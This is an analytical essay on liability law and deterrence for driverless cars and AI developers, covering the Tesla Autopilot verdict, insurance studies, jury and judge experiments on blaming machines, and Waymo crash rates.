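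The plants reported their own pollution, though Akey and Appel point out that plants can be penalized for false reports but not for high emissions alone. The environmental agency may also have become less willing to pursue nearly insolvent subsidiaries, in which case weaker enforcement caused some of the effect. Either way, the change began when claimants could no longer reach a parent company's money. The Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* reports a larger difference, with each added corporate layer associated with 39% more toxic emissions. This is weaker evidence of causation because companies with dirtier plants have more reason to add layers.

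Small independent firms can also be unable to pay in full for the harm they cause. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) examines state versions of the Superfund law, some of which made polluters strictly liable. Strict liability reduced the number and severity of accidental toxic releases overall. But in states that had it, small firms were associated with more releases, which suggests that they had specialised in riskier processes. The number of small firms had not necessarily grown.

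This is the least secure of the results. In a 2001 version, Austin and Alberini found that strict liability was associated with fewer releases only when they allowed for the possibility that states adopted it in response to their pollution. Allowing for this is sensible, since a state with many spills has more reason to toughen its law, but it makes the finding depend on how well the model captures the states' decisions. Alberini and Austin's 1999 version used state totals for releases, which cannot show whether the small firms themselves were spilling more.

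### Why insurance helped in some places and not others

Application forms for fuel tank insurance listed the tank's age, walls and leak detector, which predicted leaks well. Insurers of Texas producers could check a public record of violations. A car insurer in the 1980s knew a driver's age, address and past crashes, but not whether the driver was speeding on a given day. Premiums rose after a crash, which gave drivers some reason to take care, but much less than premiums based on their daily driving would have. This fits the theory that insurance preserves care only when insurers can observe it.

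The contracts also differed. Car insurance pays the victim, and the driver then pays a higher premium. A company that pays out on a surety bond can normally demand the money back from the firm that bought the bond, so that firm's own assets are still at risk. The Texas result is therefore better evidence for bonds than for ordinary insurance.

The studies also measure different things. Many of the gains in Texas came from risky producers leaving or shrinking, which can happen even if no remaining firm becomes more careful. Cohen and Dehejia's estimate of extra deaths grew when they held miles driven constant, so more driving does not seem to explain the deaths.

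*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* draws a similar distinction between an insurer's efforts to reduce losses and the carelessness that cover encourages. Insurance makes people safer only if those efforts outweigh the carelessness. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that insures AI, and argues that insurers have the most room to help with catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders. The tank study supports the paper's point about pricing, but the leaks it covered cost an average of $125,000 each, far less than a catastrophic accident would.

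### From wells and tanks to AI developers

The Texas study is the closest parallel to the overdeterrence claim. When small producers had to guarantee more of their cleanup costs, production moved to firms with better records. Some travel might likewise move to safer driverless taxis if drivers had to pay for more of the harm they cause. How many people would switch depends on fares, which the Texas study can't provide. The car studies also suggest that people who kept driving might take less care if ordinary insurance covered the extra cost.

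Driverless taxis should be easier to insure well than human drivers. Their operator records every trip, and one software change alters how every car in the fleet behaves. An insurer could compare crash rates before and after an update and adjust the premium. It could do some of this for human drivers by putting recorders in their cars, but it would have to persuade each driver separately.

The Bestfoods study is most relevant to underdeterrence, because a large technology company could put a dangerous model in a thinly funded subsidiary. Akey and Appel found that plants neglected pollution controls without expanding production, so the first sign of trouble at an AI company might be a smaller safety budget rather than more releases. Neglected safety work on a model could be much harder for outsiders to notice than pollution, because chemical plants have to report what they put into the ground.

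A frontier developer's risk of disaster is harder to price. Tank insurers could learn from thousands of leaks a year, all involving equipment they understood. There is no record of trillion-dollar AI accidents, so insurers cannot work out from past accidents whether a particular test halves the risk. They could still charge less to developers that passed outside tests, but if the tests were poor guides to disaster, developers would spend money on passing them and be no safer.

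The Texas oil industry also differed from AI because when a small producer could not afford a bond, a larger firm could take over its lease and pay for any likely damage. The most capable AI models come from some of the largest companies in the world, and no larger firm could take their place and remain solvent after a disaster costing $10 trillion.

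## Court awards in car cases

American drivers usually carry liability insurance that covers tens of thousands of dollars per victim, and lawyers rarely pursue them for more. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami awarded $243 million against Tesla over one crash that killed a woman and injured her boyfriend. Juries may award more against companies than against people for the same harm, but the cases that reach them differ so much that a wide gap could appear even if they valued every injury identically.

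### Why the awards are hard to compare

The median award could be a hundred times higher against carmakers than against drivers even if juries had no bias. Suppose juries always award exactly what an injury is worth, and a thousand people win cases against drivers, 900 with injuries worth $20,000 and 100 with injuries worth $2 million. To win against a carmaker, a victim usually has to pay engineers to testify about the car's design, which costs too much to be worthwhile for a $20,000 injury. Suppose, then, that ten people win cases against carmakers, all with injuries worth $2 million. The median award is $20,000 against drivers and $2 million against carmakers.

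Insurance limits widen the gap between court awards against carmakers and those against drivers. Lawyers usually settle for what a driver's policy will pay, so juries see few of the worst injuries that drivers cause. A badly injured client has more reason to go to trial against a carmaker, which could pay in full.

Carmakers also settle cases. *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (Condon, 2025) reported that most suits like the Miami one had ended in dismissal or settlement before trial. A company has the strongest reason to settle when it expects to lose badly, and if it does, the remaining verdicts will understate its liability. But if it settles ordinary claims and fights only the very large ones, the public verdicts will be unusually large. Settlement terms are normally confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which effect is bigger.

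### The crash in Key Largo

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through flashing lights, a stop sign and a T-junction at 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and Dillon Angulo had stopped there to look at the stars. The impact threw Benavides Leon 75 feet and killed her. Angulo had broken bones and a traumatic brain injury.

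McGee settled separately with Angulo and the Benavides family, but accounts of the case do not give the amounts. In May 2025 the plaintiffs offered to settle with Tesla for $60 million, and Tesla refused. Carrier Management (2025) reported that they later claimed their legal fees from the date of the offer, saying Florida law entitled them to do so. Legal costs aside, refusing made sense if Tesla expected either to lose $243 million or to pay nothing, and thought the chance of losing was less than about one in four.

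The plaintiffs' lawyers accepted that McGee was negligent, but argued that Tesla shared the blame. Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it had not designed the system for. The car checked for hands on the wheel instead of using a camera to see whether the driver was watching the road, and it did not brake automatically for obstacles outside its lane. The lawyers also objected to the name "Autopilot", because other carmakers used more modest terms such as "driver assist". McGee testified that he had "trusted the technology too much".

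Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes what may be the most damaging evidence. Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times in the three months he had owned the car, because he kept ignoring its warnings to pay attention. One lockout happened on the drive that ended in the crash. Each time, he could restore the system by shifting into park and then back into drive. An expert for the plaintiffs thought a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

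Tesla blamed McGee alone. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) pointed out that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and that he admitted he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla argued that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash, that Autopilot met or exceeded industry standards, and that McGee had neither read nor followed its warnings.

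The company also complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers had distracted the jury with other accidents, Elon Musk's predictions about self-driving cars, and accusations that Tesla had hidden crash data. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake over the data. An independent researcher had recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. In October 2025, the judge sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

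Both sides could be partly right. Perhaps no car sold in 2019 would have stopped in time, but McGee might have kept his eyes on the road in a car without Autopilot. The 23 lockouts support the plaintiffs, because Tesla's system had detected the danger and then let him carry on, but they also support Tesla's description of McGee as an exceptionally careless driver.

### How the jury divided the damages

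The jury put the total harm at $129 million. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, $59 million of this was for the pain and suffering of Benavides Leon's parents. The other $70 million was for Angulo.

| | Share of fault | Share of the $129m | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGee | 67% | $86.4m | Not on trial |
| Tesla | 33% | $42.6m | $200m |

McGee was not a defendant, so the court did not order him to pay his $86.4 million share of the compensation, which very few drivers could have paid. Tesla owed compensation only for its own share of the fault. Under the residual-manufacturer liability that Hay and Spier studied, Tesla would also have owed whatever part of McGee's share he could not pay.

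The compensatory award is mixed evidence on whether juries overcharge companies. The jurors put two-thirds of the blame on a driver who would pay nothing as a result of their verdict, which they would hardly have done if they had simply wanted to make a rich company pay. But they valued the harm at $20 million more than the plaintiffs' lawyers had asked for. Tesla argued that Angulo's damages should be no more than $15 million, citing earlier Florida awards worth $13.5 million and $8 million in today's money for injuries it considered worse than his. Tesla chose those cases to help its argument, but they suggest that his $70 million award was high.

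By Tesla's account, the plaintiffs' lawyers argued for punitive damages by telling the jury that the company was worth about $77 billion and that $236 million would be a rounding error. Nobody could have made that argument about McGee. The Supreme Court has held that a defendant's wealth cannot justify an otherwise unconstitutional punitive award, but jurors might still think about it.

In total, Tesla owes 5.7 times its share of the harm. By Shavell's reasoning about injurers who escape liability, a multiple that large would be right only if Tesla avoided paying for more than four-fifths of the harm it was responsible for. Tesla may avoid paying for much of it. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver. In most states, a driver who bears 67% of the fault collects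 nothing, so Tesla would pay nothing for its 33%. Florida law required the jury to consider how badly Tesla had behaved, but nobody asked it to estimate how often Tesla avoids paying in this way.

### The appeal

In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, as did several business groups. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

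Part of the dispute is whether Tesla should pay any punitive damages, which Florida allows only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Earlier in 2025, a Florida appeals court had rejected punitive damages in a similar case, brought after Jeremy Banner's Tesla drove into the side of a truck crossing a highway. The court reasoned that Autopilot was state of the art and complied with industry standards, and that Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misusing it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined, argues that federal judges must follow that ruling.

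The parties also disagree about Florida's cap, which limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Bloom applied it to the full $129 million, so the limit was $387 million and made no difference. The business groups would apply it only to Tesla's $42.6 million. They add that the Constitution may allow no more than one dollar of punitive damages for each dollar of compensation when the compensation is already substantial. These arguments would lead to very different bills:

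| If the appeals court... | Compensatory | Punitive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upholds the judgment | $42.6m | $200m | $242.6m |
| Caps punitive damages at three times Tesla's share | $42.6m | $127.7m | $170.3m |
| Limits punitive damages to Tesla's share | $42.6m | $42.6m | $85.1m |
| Removes punitive damages | $42.6m | $0 | $42.6m |
| Finds Tesla not liable | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Only the last two would cost Tesla less than the $60 million it refused to pay. Tesla has also asked for a cut in the compensation itself, which would reduce its share to about $23 million.

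Tesla could easily pay any of these sums. Even the full judgment is about 0.3% of the $77 billion that the plaintiffs' lawyers said the company was worth. Fintool, a financial website, quotes a Tesla securities filing that records only an "immaterial accrual" for the case.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls the verdict an "innovation tax". It argues in its brief that Tesla was exposed to liability only because it had fitted some driver assistance, since the plaintiffs never claimed that every car needs camera monitoring or limits on where drivers can use such a system. A carmaker could avoid the risk by leaving out driver assistance. Extra safety features can also cause accidents. For example, a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may brake unnecessarily and be hit from behind.

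The brief is right that the maker of a car without Autopilot would probably have paid nothing for McGee's crash. But if Autopilot led McGee to look away, it partly caused the crash, and a company that has to pay for such crashes has a reason to monitor drivers better. The main threat to useful technology is the punitive damages, which raised the amount Tesla owed far above its share of the harm.

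Autopilot is driver assistance, so McGee was supposed to watch the road throughout. The jurors had to decide whether Tesla had designed and described the system safely enough for drivers like him. They did not have to compare software with human drivers, so the verdict does not show a jury punishing a machine for being safer than a person.

A similar crash could cost the operator of a driverless car more, because there would be no driver to share the blame. If a jury valued the harm at $129 million and held the operator solely responsible, the operator would owe three times as much compensation as Tesla does, before any punitive damages.

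### Tesla's other cases

Before the Miami trial, a California jury cleared Autopilot in *Molander v. Tesla*, the first trial over a death blamed on the system (Fortune, 2023). According to FreightWaves' *Tesla settles two California Autopilot suits after recent Florida loss*, Tesla had won two lawsuits in the state by the time of the Miami verdict and settled two more there within weeks of it.

Tesla continued to settle cases in 2026. In April, it settled with the family of a teenage passenger just before jury selection. In September, it settled a suit over a Model S that hit a parked fire truck while Autopilot was on, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* notes that a trial would have put Musk's claims about Autopilot in front of jurors. Tesla has also settled with the family of Johna Story,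 a 71-year-old who was directing traffic around an earlier accident in Arizona when a Model Y killed her. Electrek describes her as the first pedestrian known to have died in a crash involving Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver assistance system. Tesla did not disclose any of the settlement amounts.

Tesla was already settling such cases before the Miami verdict, though the verdict may have made it more eager to avoid juries. In 2024 it settled with the family of an Apple engineer who died while using Autopilot, according to Fortune's *Tesla settles wrongful death lawsuit brought by family of Apple engineer* (2024). It settled with Banner's widow in July 2025, shortly before the verdict. Insurance Journal's *Tesla Settled Suit Over Autopilot Crash With Truck Crossing Highway* (2025) quotes her lawyer as saying that lawsuits against the company had "made a big difference". He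 did not give the amount. Without the settlement amounts, it is impossible to say whether Tesla paid more or less than the harm.

Electrek's *Tesla settles another wrongful death lawsuit, but not about Autopilot this time* (2026) describes a crash in Fort Lauderdale in which an 18-year-old driving at 116 mph in a 30 mph zone killed himself and a friend, his teenage passenger. The friend's family sued Tesla, alleging that one of its technicians had removed a speed limiter without the parents' consent. A carmaker can therefore be sued over a reckless human driver even when no automation is involved, and one likely reason is that it can pay.

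### Crashes that someone else caused

Driverless cars could lead to more lawsuits of this kind. Marchant and Bazzi predict that people will sue manufacturers, often successfully, over crashes their cars did not cause. A driverless car can see and react better than a person, so a lawyer can argue after almost any crash that the car should have avoided it. Marchant and Bazzi expect manufacturers to bear a larger share of liability, and perhaps to pay more in total, even as crashes become rarer.

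Smith (2017), in *Automated Driving and Product Liability*, is less worried about manufacturers bearing "a bigger slice of a smaller pie" of crash costs. He roughly estimates that those costs would be large but not extraordinary, assuming for simplicity that every car is automated.

A hypothetical example shows where the two accounts differ. Suppose human-driven cars do $100 million of harm, of which carmakers pay $2 million. Over the same distance, driverless cars are involved in crashes that do $20 million of harm. Their own errors cause $8 million of it, and other people's errors cause $12 million.

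| | Total harm | Manufacturers pay |
|---|---|---|
| Human-driven cars | $100m | $2m |
| Driverless cars, liable for their own errors | $20m | $8m |
| Driverless cars, also liable for half of the harm others cause | $20m | $14m |

Manufacturers pay four times as much as before if courts hold them liable only for their own cars' errors, and seven times as much if they must also pay for other people's errors. In either case the roads are much safer, and manufacturers pay less than the cost of the remaining harm. But ordinary drivers would not face the extra $6 million for other people's errors, since a court would not usually blame a person for lacking a machine's reactions.

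This extra liability could still do some good by giving manufacturers a reason to design cars that avoid crashes caused by other people's mistakes, if they can do so cheaply. But it does harm if it keeps people in human-driven cars, which would avoid fewer of those crashes.

Marchant and Bazzi begin with two real crashes. In December 2017, a self-driving Chevrolet Bolt belonging to Cruise, General Motors' driverless car business, started to change lanes in San Francisco and then moved back. Oscar Nilsson, who was riding a motorcycle between two lanes, hit it. The police report blamed only Nilsson, who walked away from the crash, but he later sued GM. The company settled, and Nilsson's lawyer said his client was satisfied with the result. Marchant and Bazzi doubt that a lawyer would have taken the case if a person had been driving the Bolt.

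Nilsson's suit fits the first half of their prediction, since he sued a manufacturer over a crash that the police thought he had caused. It is weaker evidence that manufacturers will have to pay for such crashes. The police report would not have settled liability, and the abandoned lane change gave Nilsson an argument. GM may also have paid a small sum to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. The Fort Lauderdale case also suggests that a rich defendant can attract a lawsuit even when no unusual technology is involved.

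The other crash happened in March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across an unlit road. Marchant and Bazzi think a human driver would probably have hit her too. But the car's laser sensors, which work in the dark, reportedly detected her six seconds before the crash, early enough for the car to stop. Uber had disabled the automatic braking, and the employee behind the wheel was watching a television show on her phone. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's relatives for an undisclosed sum.

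Herzberg's death raises the question of whether courts should expect more of a machine than of a person. Her case is a poor test of whether blameless companies have to pay, because Uber had switched off a safety feature and its employee was not watching the road. Both test cars also had a human in the driver's seat, and neither case reached a jury, so the two cases cannot show how a jury would treat a company whose driverless car was not at fault.

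### What large awards would add to a fare

The size of awards could determine whether a driverless taxi can compete with a human driver. According to Smith, crashes kill about 35,000 people a year in the United States, where people drive about three trillion miles. That is one death for every 86 million miles. Suppose a driverless taxi company cuts the rate by 80%, to one death for every 430 million miles, and has to pay for all of them. The cost per mile depends on the payment for each death:

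| Payment for each death | Cost per mile |
|---|---|
| $10m, roughly the value US regulators put on a life | 2.3 cents |
| $59m, the Miami jury's figure for the parents' loss | 14 cents |
| $242.6m, Tesla's whole bill in the Miami case | 57 cents |

If a human driver's insurer paid $50,000 for each death, the cost would be about 0.06 cents a mile, even at the higher death rate. If the company paid $10 million for each death, a modest saving in running costs could make up the difference. At $59 million a death, the company would probably struggle to compete, and at $242.6 million, liability for deaths alone would cost almost as much as running the human-driven car in the earlier example.

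The bottom row is an extreme case. It includes compensation for a surviving victim and punishment for what the jury considered serious misconduct, and no company would be liable for every death in a crash involving its cars. But even if the average were low, a company could not use it to predict what its next case will cost. Smith warns that a company that cannot predict its liability may delay its product or charge more to be safe. He thinks a taxi service could cope better than a carmaker, because it can adjust its fares as claims come in, while a carmaker has to set its price before the car is driven.

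## Experiments on how jurors and judges treat machines and people

To test whether courts award higher damages for a machine's mistake than for a person's, researchers have had judges and, more often, members of the public read about the same crash, changing only whether the driver was a person or a machine. Real verdicts cannot settle the question because they involve different crashes.

### The same crash in front of 967 judges

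In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) gave short written cases to 967 judges, nearly all of them American, at training conferences. In each case, a taxi hit a pedestrian after glare from a mirrored building confused either a human driver or the sensors of a driverless car. The same company owned both kinds of taxi, and the judges read that the two had similar accident rates.

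One group of 531 judges divided the fault between the taxi and a pedestrian who had been jaywalking and glancing at her phone. The other 436 judges considered a pedestrian hit on a crossing. The company had accepted full liability in that case, so they only had to set damages for her pain and suffering from a severe concussion and lasting memory problems.

| | Human driver | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
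| Average share of fault put on the taxi | 43% | 52% |
| Judges who put at least half the fault on the taxi | 51% | 67% |
| Average award for pain and suffering | $256,000 | $330,000 |
| Median award | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Judges who awarded nothing | 21 of 167 | 9 of 172 |
| Judges who awarded $1 million or more | 15 of 167 | 23 of 172 |

The nine-point gap in fault could cost a company more than 9% of the damages, because in the states where these judges sit, a pedestrian who bears more than half the fault collects nothing. If the harm is $10,000, a company with 49% of the fault owes nothing, and a company with 50% owes $5,000.

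The judges also seem to have treated some people worse than others. In Minnesota and Texas, the human driver was called Brad, DeShawn or Bonnie. Judges put 39% of the fault on Brad, 43% on DeShawn, 47% on Bonnie and 52% on the machine. The machine's share was significantly higher than either man's, but not significantly higher than Bonnie's.

A judge could reasonably find more fault with the machine, because a driver has a split second to react while a company's engineers have months to test for glare. A larger award for an identical injury is harder to justify. Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that some judges may have imagined a harder impact from the self-driving car, since human drivers often brake just before they hit someone, or let their view of the company's conduct affect the compensation. The gap was largest among judges who identified as Republicans, whose average award was $365,000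 when the car drove itself and $172,000 when a person drove. Democrats' averages were $430,000 and $409,000.

The evidence on damages is weaker than the evidence on fault. The typical award was the same for both drivers, and the difference in awards of $1 million or more could be due to chance. However, a test using all the awards found a significant difference. More than a fifth of the judges gave no figure, many because they wanted more information. A real trial would provide that information, along with the company's account of why it had chosen driverless cars.

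Even taken at face value, the 29% gap in average awards is modest. In the earlier example, the driverless car did 2 cents of harm a mile, so a gap of this size would add about 0.6 cents a mile to the fare, while tripled awards would add 4 cents. Human drivers in that example left 6 cents of harm a mile unpaid, which would put the safer car at a much greater disadvantage than the gap in awards would.

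### Sudden dangers and foreseeable ones

Psychologists at Cardiff University found that people do not always blame a machine more than a person. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (2023), Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues showed 206 people in Britain six traffic incidents and asked them to rate the driver's blame from 0 to 10. Half read that the driver was an advanced autonomous system with an impeccable safety record, and half that it was an experienced person with an equally good record.

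Participants blamed the machine more than the human driver in five of the six incidents. The effect was small, with the type of driver explaining about 4% of the variation between participants, and it disappeared when the car narrowly avoided a collision.

In the exception, a car was passing a stopped bus when pedestrians stepped out from in front of the bus, and participants blamed the human driver more than the machine. Zhang and colleagues thought this was because people expect a good driver to guess that passengers may cross the road after getting off a bus, but expect a machine to be better at reacting to a surprise.

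A follow-up experiment tested this explanation on another 200 people. In one version of a crash, a pedestrian faced the road and looked both ways before stepping out. In another, the pedestrian had their back to the road and stepped backwards into it. Across four pairs of scenarios like this, participants blamed the human more when there had been a clear warning and the machine more when there had not. The result fits the explanation, but it was only just statistically significant.

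A later Cardiff paper looked at cars that cross the centre line, for example to avoid a pedestrian or let an ambulance through. Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, in *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (2026), ran three experiments with 129, 152 and 171 people:

| What the car did | Whom participants blamed more |
|---|---|
| Crossed a broken line, which is legal | The machine in emergencies, neither in calmer situations |
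| Crossed double solid lines, which is illegal | The machine, by 4.5 to 3.9 out of 10 |
| Stayed in its lane to avoid breaking the law | The machine |

The last result surprised the researchers, who had expected people to forgive a machine that obeyed the law. Participants blamed the machine more than a human whether or not it broke the law. But whether the car happened to hit something mattered far more than who was driving. When the car crossed double solid lines, average blame was 5.5 if it then hit something and 2.9 if it just missed, a difference nearly four times as large as the one between machine and human. Zhang and colleagues describe the machine-human gap as small in practical terms.

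It is unclear whether the gap between how people judge machines and humans grows or shrinks as the harm gets worse. In *Not All Mistakes Are Judged Alike*, Joo, Lee-Won and Kim (2026) asked 800 people about either a minor or a fatal driving error by a person or an algorithm. Participants were more forgiving of the person when the error was minor, but judged both harshly when it was fatal. In the 2023 Cardiff experiments, however, the gap appeared only when there was a collision. The results may differ because Joo and colleagues measured tolerance and trust instead of blame, and after a death both may already be so low for a person that they can hardly be lower for a machine. If awards followed the pattern Joo and colleagues found, juries would be least biased in the cases that cost companies the most.

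### When a person and a machine share the driving

An experiment by Edmond Awad and colleagues seems to contradict most of these results. They described crashes in which a car controlled by both a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one of the two had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

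Rachlinski and Wistrich point out that Awad's participants compared a human and a machine in the same car, while the judges compared a taxi with a pedestrian. People may put most of the blame on someone whose job is to catch the machine's mistakes and who fails to do so. Nobody has that job in a driverless taxi. In a later pair of studies by Awad, Matija Franklin and David Lagnado, either a human or an autonomous car caused the accident, and participants blamed the autonomous car more.

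The type of danger could also matter. The Cardiff results suggest that people would be harder on the human in a shared car if the human had time to see the problem coming. The wording of a scenario can matter too. Peng Liu and Yong Du found that people blamed the automation more than the human in a car that both could drive, the opposite of Awad's result. But Zhang and colleagues note that Liu and Du called the machine's error a "malfunction" and the human's "inattentiveness", which are different kinds of failure.

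In legal terms, a car that shares control with its driver resembles one with driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot. The Miami jury took much the same view as Awad's participants when it put two-thirds of the fault on a driver who had dropped his phone. A driverless taxi is closer to the car in the judges' experiment, so any bias against machines is likely to matter more for driverless cars than for driver assistance.

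### Blame for crashes that someone else caused

Experiments give some support to Marchant and Bazzi's prediction that people will successfully sue over crashes a driverless car did not cause. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe a study by Adam Waytz and colleagues in which people in a driving simulator had a crash that was clearly another car's fault. Participants who drove themselves blamed the other car, but those who used an autonomous system blamed the system. In a study by Liu, Du and Xu, people who read about crashes held a self-driving car more responsible than an ordinary one, even when a third party caused the crash.

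The 2026 Cardiff experiments suggest a limit to this. When a car legally crossed the centre line and hit a vehicle backing out of a driveway, for example, participants on average blamed the reversing driver more than the machine. People may put some blame on a machine that did nothing wrong but still blame someone else more. Even a small share of the blame can be expensive in states that let a victim collect the whole award from any defendant partly at fault.

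### Machines, companies and deep pockets

A jury that awarded more in damages against a driverless taxi than against a private driver could be reacting to the machine, to its owner being a company, or to the company's wealth.

The same company paid in both versions of the judges' experiment, so the experiment isolates the effect of the machine. In 1989, Valerie Hans and David Ermann isolated the effect of the defendant being a company. Rachlinski and Wistrich report that Hans and Ermann's mock jurors held a corporation liable for more parts of a claim than they did an individual who had done the same thing.

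According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Hans found no support for a simple version of the "deep pockets" theory, a popular explanation for such results. The theory is that jurors award more because a company can afford it. The jurors Hans studied expected better conduct from corporations than from individuals. They were also suspicious of injured people who sued, which would tend to help a company.

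If jurors hold companies to a higher standard, a company can reduce its liability by testing its cars more thoroughly and keeping records to prove it. That extra care would not help if jurors simply made richer defendants pay more. Hans's finding does not rule out that wealth matters in some cases, especially for punitive damages, where a lawyer may tell the jury what the company is worth.

A taxi company with human drivers is already subject to jurors' attitudes towards companies, so switching to driverless cars would add only their attitudes towards machines. Compared with a private driver, a driverless taxi company would face both. But jurors' attitudes towards machines may not always count against the company. Charles Naquin and Terri Kurtzberg found that people held organisations less accountable for accidents caused by technology than for accidents caused by human error. In a study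 by Kevin Tobia and colleagues, mock jurors were less likely to find a doctor liable if the doctor's decision agreed with an algorithm's.

### From blame to money

A blame rating of 7 out of 10 does not translate into a sum of money. In the Cardiff experiments, a participant could give both the car and the pedestrian an 8, whereas a jury's percentages must add up to 100. People may also blame one party and expect another to pay. Nguyen and colleagues cite a survey in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 people put much of the blame for crashes involving driverless cars on manufacturers and the government, although victims often cannot sue the government.

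In an experiment in South Korea, reported in *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability* (Cho and colleagues, 2026), 6,200 adults each watched animations of six night-time crashes. For each crash, participants divided the fault and chose an award for pain and suffering, on top of a fixed economic loss of 30 million won (about $22,500). In some scenarios the driverless car was better than a person at avoiding accidents, and in others it was only as good. This comparison matters for overdeterrence because the American judges had read about a driverless car that was no safer than a human driver.

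Data collection ended in March 2026, but the study's public registration gives results only for a pilot with 300 people. The pilot found some bias against driverless cars in assigning fault but none in setting damages. This fits the judges' results, where the gap in fault was also clearer than the gap in awards. Unlike the judges, who each saw only one kind of driver, every participant in the Korean study judged both human drivers and driverless cars. This is a weakness because some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for and made their answers for the two more similar.

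Nobody in the judges', Cardiff or Korean experiments had to reach a verdict with other people. A real jury hears experts from both sides and then has to agree on a verdict. Discussion might correct one juror's distrust of machines or spread it to the others.

Jurors may also choose percentages of fault that produce the payment they want. Nguyen and colleagues describe research by Eli Best and John Donohue on real verdicts in states where victims who are more than half at fault get nothing. Juries in those states were less likely to find a victim more than half at fault than juries in states without that rule. The states may differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that a jury's percentages do not measure blame alone, so blame ratings are better evidence of which way a jury might lean than of how much it would award.

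### Blaming an AI system that cannot pay

People who blame a machine do not always blame the company behind it. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act individually as mock jurors in cases of harm involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice and the deletion of a business's data. About 36% assigned some of the fault to the AI system. The researchers then told all the participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

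Three participants had started with the same division in a case about a leaked manuscript:

| | Victim | Company that deployed the AI | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant's revised answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another's | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The third's | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Only the first of these revisions moved the AI system's whole share to the company. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user. Often participants had scaled up everyone's share in proportion, but in 26 answers the victim or user received more than a proportional increase. Assigning more fault to the victim reduces the compensation, and a user who is assigned more may be unable to pay.

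Nguyen and colleagues suggest making companies and users who were careless with generative AI jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the whole award from either. In the first revised answer, a company whose user had no money would then owe 90% of the harm instead of 55%. This is much like the residual-manufacturer liability that Hay and Spier studied, except that the user would not have to pay first. It would not help a victim if the jury had shifted the fault to them.

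One objection is that jurors might assign a little fault to an innocent company so that the victim could collect everything from it. To test this, the researchers showed participants how their percentages would change each party's bill under several legal rules. Participants rarely changed their percentages enough to alter who could be made to pay. They did so in 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 in a control group. But the researchers did not tell participants how much money each party had. Jurors who knew that the user was broke and the company was worth billions might be more tempted to blame the company.

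## Whether liability has held back safer products

If liability holds back machines that are safer than people, it should be holding back Waymo's taxis, because they compete directly with human drivers and Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, has the money to pay for serious crashes. By the end of June 2026, the taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

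### How safe driverless taxis are

Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on similar streets:

| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone had an injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% fewer |
| Someone died or had a serious injury | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% fewer |

The human rates come from police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, since NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of them. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The comparison includes crashes that other people caused.

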